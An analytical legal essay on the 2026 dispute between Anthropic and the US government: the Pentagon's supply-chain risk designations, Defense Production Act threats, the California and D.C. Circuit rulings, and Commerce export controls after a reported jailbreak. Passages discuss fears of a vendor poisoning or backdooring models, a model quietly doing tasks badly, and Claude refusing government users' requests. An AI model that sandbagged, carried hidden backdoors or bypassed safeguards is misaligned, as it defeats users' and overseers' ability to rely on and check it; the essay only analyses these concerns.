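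On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense firms. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so an order this broad needed authority from the Supply Chain Security Act.

Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that a product safe enough to use for another six months cannot be an urgent danger, and they point to the military's use of Claude in the strikes on Iran. The Pentagon could partly answer that a buyer may urgently want to stop installing new versions of a product and still need months to replace the version it has, particularly in the middle of a war. But that answer supports refusing the next model, which the Pentagon could already do, because no new Claude model entered its systems without its approval.

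### How the civilian agencies responded

Many agencies acted before anyone had made a formal finding. On the day of the president's post, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for the government, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that his department was ending its use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

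These details come from government records, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed agency by agency. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency would normally do that work before deciding to drop a product. A few of the agencies that Anthropic sued took only interim measures or no relevant action.

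The president's post rested on neither supply-chain statute. Wiley Rein observed in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had issued no exclusion order under the Supply Chain Security Act and no government-wide instructions to carry out the president's directive. The government defended the directive as ordinary presidential supervision of the executive branch. That argument is respectable when a president tells agencies to review a product. It is weaker when he orders all of them to drop a named company, because Congress gave purchasing decisions to the agencies, and Rozenshtein found that none of them had examined whether Claude served its needs or put its work at risk.

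### Michael's memorandum

The Pentagon's only analysis supporting its designation of Anthropic under Section 3252 was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who led the department's research and engineering, not its intelligence work. He was also the official negotiating with Amodei, so the Pentagon relied on its own negotiator to assess whether Anthropic was dangerous.

Michael made a technical argument and an argument about character. The technical argument was that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The model could also "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Michael did not explain how Anthropic, which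 cannot alter a deployed model, would do any of this. His point about the opacity of new models is much stronger, but it is not specific to Anthropic.

The argument about character was meant to explain why Anthropic in particular was dangerous. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages from a manageable business negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for what he called an approval role in operational decisions, then used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

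The Pentagon's concern about the first of these stages was practical, and readers can take it seriously without accepting the rest. Endrias and Rozenshtein think the designation is unlawful, but they grant that a vendor able to restrict uses during a war creates a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He stresses the "operational uncertainty" created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

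This argument supports declining to depend on such a vendor, but it doesn't make the vendor a saboteur. Michael wrote that the restrictive terms gave Anthropic "an operational veto" and that this by itself met the definition in Section 3252. But sabotage works because the victim doesn't know about it. The Pentagon had read and signed these terms, and a written restriction works only if the customer knows about it.

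The complaint about the press is the weakest. A company that argues its case in the newspapers is irritating to negotiate with, but it is hard to see why it would be more likely to corrupt a model in secret. The government later produced something closer to evidence of hostility, an internal memo in which Amodei called the safety terms between OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both of lying. The Information published the memo on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, so it cannot have been among his reasons.

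Michael also left out the milder measures that the statute requires the Pentagon to consider. Hegseth did not mention any in his letters to Congress either, although the law required the letters to discuss them.

### Ending a contract instead

Government contracts usually let an agency terminate for convenience, meaning even if the supplier is not at fault. The Pentagon could also have let its agreement with Anthropic run out. Where it used Claude through another company's product, as it did with Palantir's, it could have told that company not to use Anthropic on that contract.

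Federal purchasing rules let the government suspend or debar a supplier it thinks it cannot trust, which bars the company from government contracts. The company gets notice and a chance to respond. An official whom the rules shield from political pressure must then make findings on listed grounds, and a court can review them. Rozenshtein quotes the procurement scholar Tillipman, who notes that contractors call exclusion "the corporate death penalty" and says that "blacklisting by tweet" isn't among the government's tools. The rules also forbid using exclusion as a punishment.

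These remedies are slower and have to proceed contract by contract or through a formal case, which would have frustrated an official who sincerely believed that Claude might fail in combat. But if the Pentagon mainly wanted models without usage limits, it could have bought them from another company, as it did within hours when it signed with OpenAI. The broader measures also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers, which the Pentagon did not need to do to replace a supplier.

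### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has always made most of it temporary. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. In December Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It was therefore in force when Hegseth made his threat. A stopgap spending law signed in early September extended it again to December 11, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

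The compulsory powers are in the act's first title and vary greatly in reach. Under the mildest, priority, the president can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. For Claude, it would mean handling the Pentagon's requests before others. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on such conditions as he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. Rozenshtein, drawing on work by the former military appeals judge James Baker, writes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.

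Neither power was designed for a dispute over usage terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using the first title the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A trained model is not scarce in the way copper is, because the developer can copy it, but the computers needed to run it may be scarce. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the government had many other vendors to choose from.

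Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training and safety tests. That precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI. But an order to report information falls under a different title of the act than an order to supply a service, and is far milder.

Whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what exactly the Pentagon ordered. If it demanded the existing Claude Gov without the two usage bans, the government would say it wanted the same product on different terms, and the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses seems to cover that. Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. The regulations partly support Anthropic, since a company may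 refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government in this case, and that seems right.

The order would have gained the government rather little. The bans existed only in the contract, so removing them would have changed the legal position of an officer who did what they prohibited, but not the software. The order would have mattered more for future models and for the principle that a supplier may not set such limits.

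An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have a weaker legal basis. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize the government to force a company to produce something it does not already make. The Supreme Court has recently been unwilling to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, even for national security. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Retraining also raises a free-speech question that no court has settled. If choosing a model's values is a form of expression, the order would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects.

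Compulsion is also hard to enforce in practice. Training a model well takes skill and judgment from people who want it to work. A court can order engineers to do the job but cannot easily tell whether they have done it badly on purpose. The Pentagon said it was afraid engineers would do this.

### Steel mills and iPhones

Harry Truman went further than Hegseth threatened to. In April 1952, with a national steel strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Truman lacked the power to do this. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Defense Production Act already had procedures for taking property, but the government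 told the Court they were too cumbersome for the emergency.

The steel case shows that a war does not by itself allow a president to take over private production. But Truman relied on the powers of his office, while Hegseth would have relied on a statute that expressly lets the president compel contracts. The case is therefore relevant only where an order exceeds the statute, as an order to retrain Claude might. The demands also differ, because Truman wanted the mills to keep making the same steel and did not object to how the companies let customers use it.

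Apple's dispute with the FBI is closer in substance. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected that the government was conscripting its engineers to break the security of its own product. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before any higher court ruled. In a separate case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

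Anthropic could make nearly the same objection to forced retraining, but the FBI relied on a much weaker law, the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts fill gaps in their procedures and gives no general power to compel production. But the FBI also asked for less. It had a warrant for one phone, whereas the Pentagon wanted a model it could use indefinitely for purposes that no judge would review. Apple also argued that the software, once it existed, would endanger all its customers. Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because Claude Gov is a separate model and retraining it need not affect the public one. Neither Apple's case nor the steel companies' case offers much guidance on the milder demand, for the existing Claude without the contract terms, because nobody would have to build anything.

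Hegseth dropped the idea of compulsion by February 27 and issued no order under the act. If he had issued one, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to block the order temporarily, because refusing a valid order is a crime. The risk of prosecution gives the act some force even when nobody invokes it, and Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that "the availability of potential authority" can be leverage enough. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could still declare an emergency over AI, but would have to do it openly before ordering a developer to comply.

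## What two courts decided about the Anthropic exclusion

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and only one court can hear challenges under one of them. A supplier that an agency excludes under the Supply Chain Security Act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion. Section 3252, the other statute, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary lawsuit before Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also used that lawsuit to challenge the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors.

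Neither court could decide the whole dispute. Lin was reviewing three measures, including the broadest and the most hostile. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one, which excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. This division explains part of the difference between the results, and the wording of the statutes explains more. But the judges also disagreed about facts common to both cases, since the Pentagon relied largely on Michael's four-page memorandum to defend both designations.

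### The first rulings, in March and April

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three measures while her case continued. In her decision, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found them far broader than needed to address the danger officials had described. The president's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude. Hegseth's order would have barred a company from defense work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. Lin still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

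On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case was pending, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the news site MeriTalk, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, Anthropic, against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. For the next few months, then, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies, but contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

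### Whether a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent

Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. In her final ruling of August 27, Lin held that this covers hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, but not a company openly insisting on its terms.

By then the government had narrowed its claims considerably. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model and relied instead on an argument about trust. They argued that Anthropic might poison a future model because it had been hostile in public and an executive had questioned one operation. Lin found nothing connecting that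 conduct to a risk of sabotage. Many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could put something harmful into an update, and asking questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier an adversary.

The Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person". On September 25 Katsas, joined by Rao, held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. They defined manipulating a product as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling it, and denying a function as declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he thought them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses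 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two rulings are compatible on this point. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and Lin did not interpret the 2018 Act. Whether the majority read the Act correctly is less clear. The text gives its reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed threats, the introduction of unwanted functions. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and judges commonly read a general term in that position as covering only things of the same kind.

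### Training as a form of manipulation

Anthropic argued that it could not manipulate Claude after delivery because it has no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon will always need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version's behavior during training. Katsas had already raised the issue of changing versions at the oral argument on May 19. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported him saying that it hardly mattered which version the judges considered, since AI would be totally different in three months.

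During training, Anthropic decides what Claude will do and what it will refuse. Under the majority's definition, those decisions count as manipulating the product's design. When Claude then refuses a task, it denies the customer a function. The risk that Anthropic will train Claude to refuse tasks therefore counts as a supply-chain risk, even if the company does so openly and for good reasons.

The majority could base the first step on Anthropic's own descriptions of its work. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and trains it to conform to a constitution. Katsas also quoted Amodei's account of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic considers this a strength, but a buyer who wants a tool that follows instructions may reasonably disagree.

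The connection to the actual dispute is weaker. The two limits the Pentagon wanted removed were contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The majority wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government's lawyers kept citing in California involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

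The majority also relied on the executive's question about a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, and Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

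All of this makes it reasonable to worry that a company that cares so much about two limits, and trains its values into its products, may one day train in those limits too. The Pentagon could easily catch an outright refusal, because it tests each new model and its testers could ask for the task. They would have more trouble detecting a model that accepted the task and did it badly without saying so, but nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had ever built or planned such a model.

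The majority's reasoning applies to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If any such training can count as manipulation, the definition barely separates dangerous suppliers from safe ones. An official must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority gave those findings considerable deference. A developer's risk of exclusion then depends largely on whether officials object to the limits it has chosen. Pentagon officials probably won't object to a model that refuses to help a stranger make nerve gas, but they might object to one that refuses to select targets.

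Other technical safeguards would be no safer under this reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers control its product even more directly than training does, and OpenAI is in a stronger position than Anthropic mainly because the Pentagon agreed to them. The reasoning also applies outside the military, since the head of any executive agency may use the Act for that agency's purchases.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

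Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, concluded that Anthropic did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read "manipulate" as close in meaning to the words listed with it, such as "sabotage", and found in the legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". In her view the Act covers intentional, deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. At the oral argument she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she could see no evidence of malice in Michael's memorandum. On her reading, the lack of malice was enough to decide the case.

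She also objected to the effect of the majority's definition on contracts. She wrote that, under that definition, a supplier willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once the Pentagon considered the restriction unreasonable. A developer therefore could not protect itself by putting its limits in the contract instead of the model.

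Henderson then said that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the most likely replacements, had filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

Any very large customer can drop a supplier that rejects its terms, but a designation also removes the developer from other companies' Pentagon contracts and attaches a label that customers with no military business may take as a warning. Signing the clause might not protect a developer from designation. A supplier that accepted any lawful use today and later trained its next model to refuse something lawful would fit the majority's definition at least as well as Anthropic did.

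### Whether the motive was speech or the refusal of a term

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether those arguments caused the harm.

In California, the government's lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that bargaining with the government can raise questions of great public concern, as the Supreme Court held in *Janus*, a 2018 case about public-sector unions. She thought the question of how to limit the government's use of frontier AI was clearly one of them.

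Lin then looked at what the officials had written. Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and treated its conduct in the press as increasing the risk. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations were in the news. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to show that it would have done the same without that motive.

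The government failed to show this, partly because of its own argument about model poisoning. Its lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had signed on February 27. On that view, the refusal to sign cannot by itself explain the measures.

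The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from much the same chronology. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that Anthropic had advocated safety limits since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract and trying to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted against the company only when the talks over the clause broke down. Katsas called Hegseth's statements "pungent", but said Hegseth was essentially complaining about a contract term.

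The majority explains the ultimatum better. On February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the clause, Hegseth told him what would follow if Anthropic did not accept it. If the company had signed, it very probably would not have been penalized. Lin herself thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal even after punishing Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal of the clause does not explain everything the government did. Wanting different contract terms gave the Pentagon no reason to care who designed an arts agency's website, or to forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. These wider measures are the strongest evidence of punishment, and only Lin had to rule on them. The refusal is enough to explain the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, although Michael's remarks about the press are hard to reconcile with a dispute purely about contract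 terms.

The two rulings still conflict over the designations themselves. Hegseth signed both determinations on March 3, and Michael's memorandum supported both. Lin found that Hegseth made one in retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit could "discern no causal connection" between the speech and the other. Henderson did not reach the retaliation question, because she had already decided that the Act did not authorize the exclusion.

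### Whether Anthropic had fair notice

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to hear a company before taking away something the company has a right to. Lin compared Anthropic's position to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid others to sell them liquor. Like those drinkers, Anthropic faced both public disgrace and a legal restriction, because the government had called it a danger to the country and barred it from even being considered for federal work.

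Lin thought an earlier hearing could have made a difference because Anthropic could have explained that it had no means of disabling Claude during an operation, which was Michael's main fear. She saw no emergency that justified skipping the hearing. The remaining worry was about future models, but the Pentagon decides when any new model enters its systems.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought any mistake about notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth declined to reconsider. Because Anthropic had argued its case and lost, it could no longer show that arguing earlier would have helped. The majority also held that, because the government needed to move quickly, it could constitutionally hear the company after excluding it.

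A hearing after the fact is worth less when the official in charge has already announced the result. Hegseth ended his attack on the company in a February 27 post with the words "This decision is final". The D.C. Circuit had also been stricter five weeks earlier, in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies. As Lin noted, the court said in that case that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the final decision would have had no effect.

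Anthropic might not have gained much from winning on notice alone. In the Hesai case, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the designation in place. Anthropic could likewise have won a better hearing while its product remained excluded.

### Whether the Pentagon considered milder measures

Both statutes allow exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither Michael's memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed such measures, so Lin inferred that Hegseth had merely asserted that none were reasonably available, without making a reasoned determination. She also held that the Pentagon had broken its own rules by taking the risk assessment from Michael instead of its under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025, but he did not claim that anyone had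 changed the rules.

The obvious alternative to excluding Anthropic was to end its contracts, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government's lawyers told Lin that ending the contracts would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem, and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

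The D.C. Circuit majority compared the exclusion with a different alternative, an inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. It reasoned that Hegseth could avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of such an inquiry by making "a clean break". This is persuasive as a practical matter, because Claude was built into other companies' products and tracing each use would have taken a long time. It is less persuasive when the alternative is ending the contracts, as Lin considered. That would also have been a fairly clean break, though the Pentagon would have had to deal with subcontractors separately.

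Much of the disagreement is about how far judges should trust an official who invokes national security. The majority said national security assessments call for more deference. Lin accepted that she owed deference but thought the reasons were a pretext, partly because officials had prepared them so quickly after Hegseth announced the result. Michael also kept negotiating afterwards, and other officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from the supplier of a critical system.

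### What remains in force

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, including the secondary boycott. She also decided on a permanent injunction barring the agencies from carrying out the president's order. The government asked for a seven-day delay, but she refused because it had complied with her March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

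Anthropic lost one claim before Judge Lin, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It had cited statutes on federal purchasing, and Lin held that breaking a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. A future president might therefore have more success with an order that was worded more calmly, gave the company notice first and did not attack its opinions.

The exclusion under the Supply Chain Security Act remains in force. The Pentagon may not use Claude in the systems covered by the exclusion, and contractors may not use it in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors may still do other business with Anthropic, and Hegseth had no authority to order them to stop, but some may stop voluntarily if they find it too much trouble to keep that business separate from their Pentagon work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers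 at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complains that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with one conclusory sentence about urgency. It says this gave an American company less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations receive.

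The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are few, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California make this petition stronger than most. Even if the court grants it, the exclusion will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges suspend it.

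The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerns only the March injunction. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin ruled in August. A permanent injunction normally supersedes a preliminary one, so the government would have to appeal the August ruling to get a full review of her reasoning. If the Ninth Circuit then agreed with Lin about retaliation and the full D.C. Circuit agreed with Katsas, the two appeals courts would disagree about why Hegseth acted as he did on March 3, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

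## Export controls on a model already released

In June 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on Claude, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models because officials thought the models' limits were too weak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly restricted the release of a frontier model. The department relied on export law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals, so the order applied to foreigners everywhere, including some of Anthropic's employees.

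### How access to a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

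If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US export regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as an engineer on a work visa.

BIS usually imposes controls through published rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and doesn't bind competitors who sell something similar. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking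 equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the law fits a model's weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Controls on weights would not affect ordinary Claude users, who never receive them. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled item.

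Remote access to a model is the hardest to classify as an export, because the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets a reply while the model stays on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked it.

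### From release to withdrawal in three days

Officials began to distrust Anthropic's handling of Mythos before the June release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told it of about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration then threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked the telecommunications company's access without any such threat. The NSA was reportedly already pressing for emergency controls.

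On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Bessent.

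The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. An "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or making it available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The requirement had no end date, and violations carried civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

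Each side blamed the other for the escalation. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

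### What Anthropic undertook to get the models back

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his second letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5 remained. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted any safeguard.

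Lutnick removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists a third commitment, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

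These undertakings are vague. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes more specific public promises. The company said it would give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. None of the reported undertakings concerns the two usage bans that Anthropic was defending against the Pentagon.

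Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported, and said it does so in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Whether the danger justified a precaution

The government had reason to worry. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. An official who learns on Thursday that a respected company has bypassed the safeguards cannot know by Friday how serious the weakness is. Withdrawing a model for a few weeks is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government needed the time to harden its own systems.

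Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard but thought the result was minor. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass had only let through requests within that margin.

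Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. The R Street Institute quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's staff had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

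Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported results gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked, which would have been an official's main concern. On that point, Anthropic could say that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government has published nothing to contradict this. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested both the old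 and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness made the order necessary.

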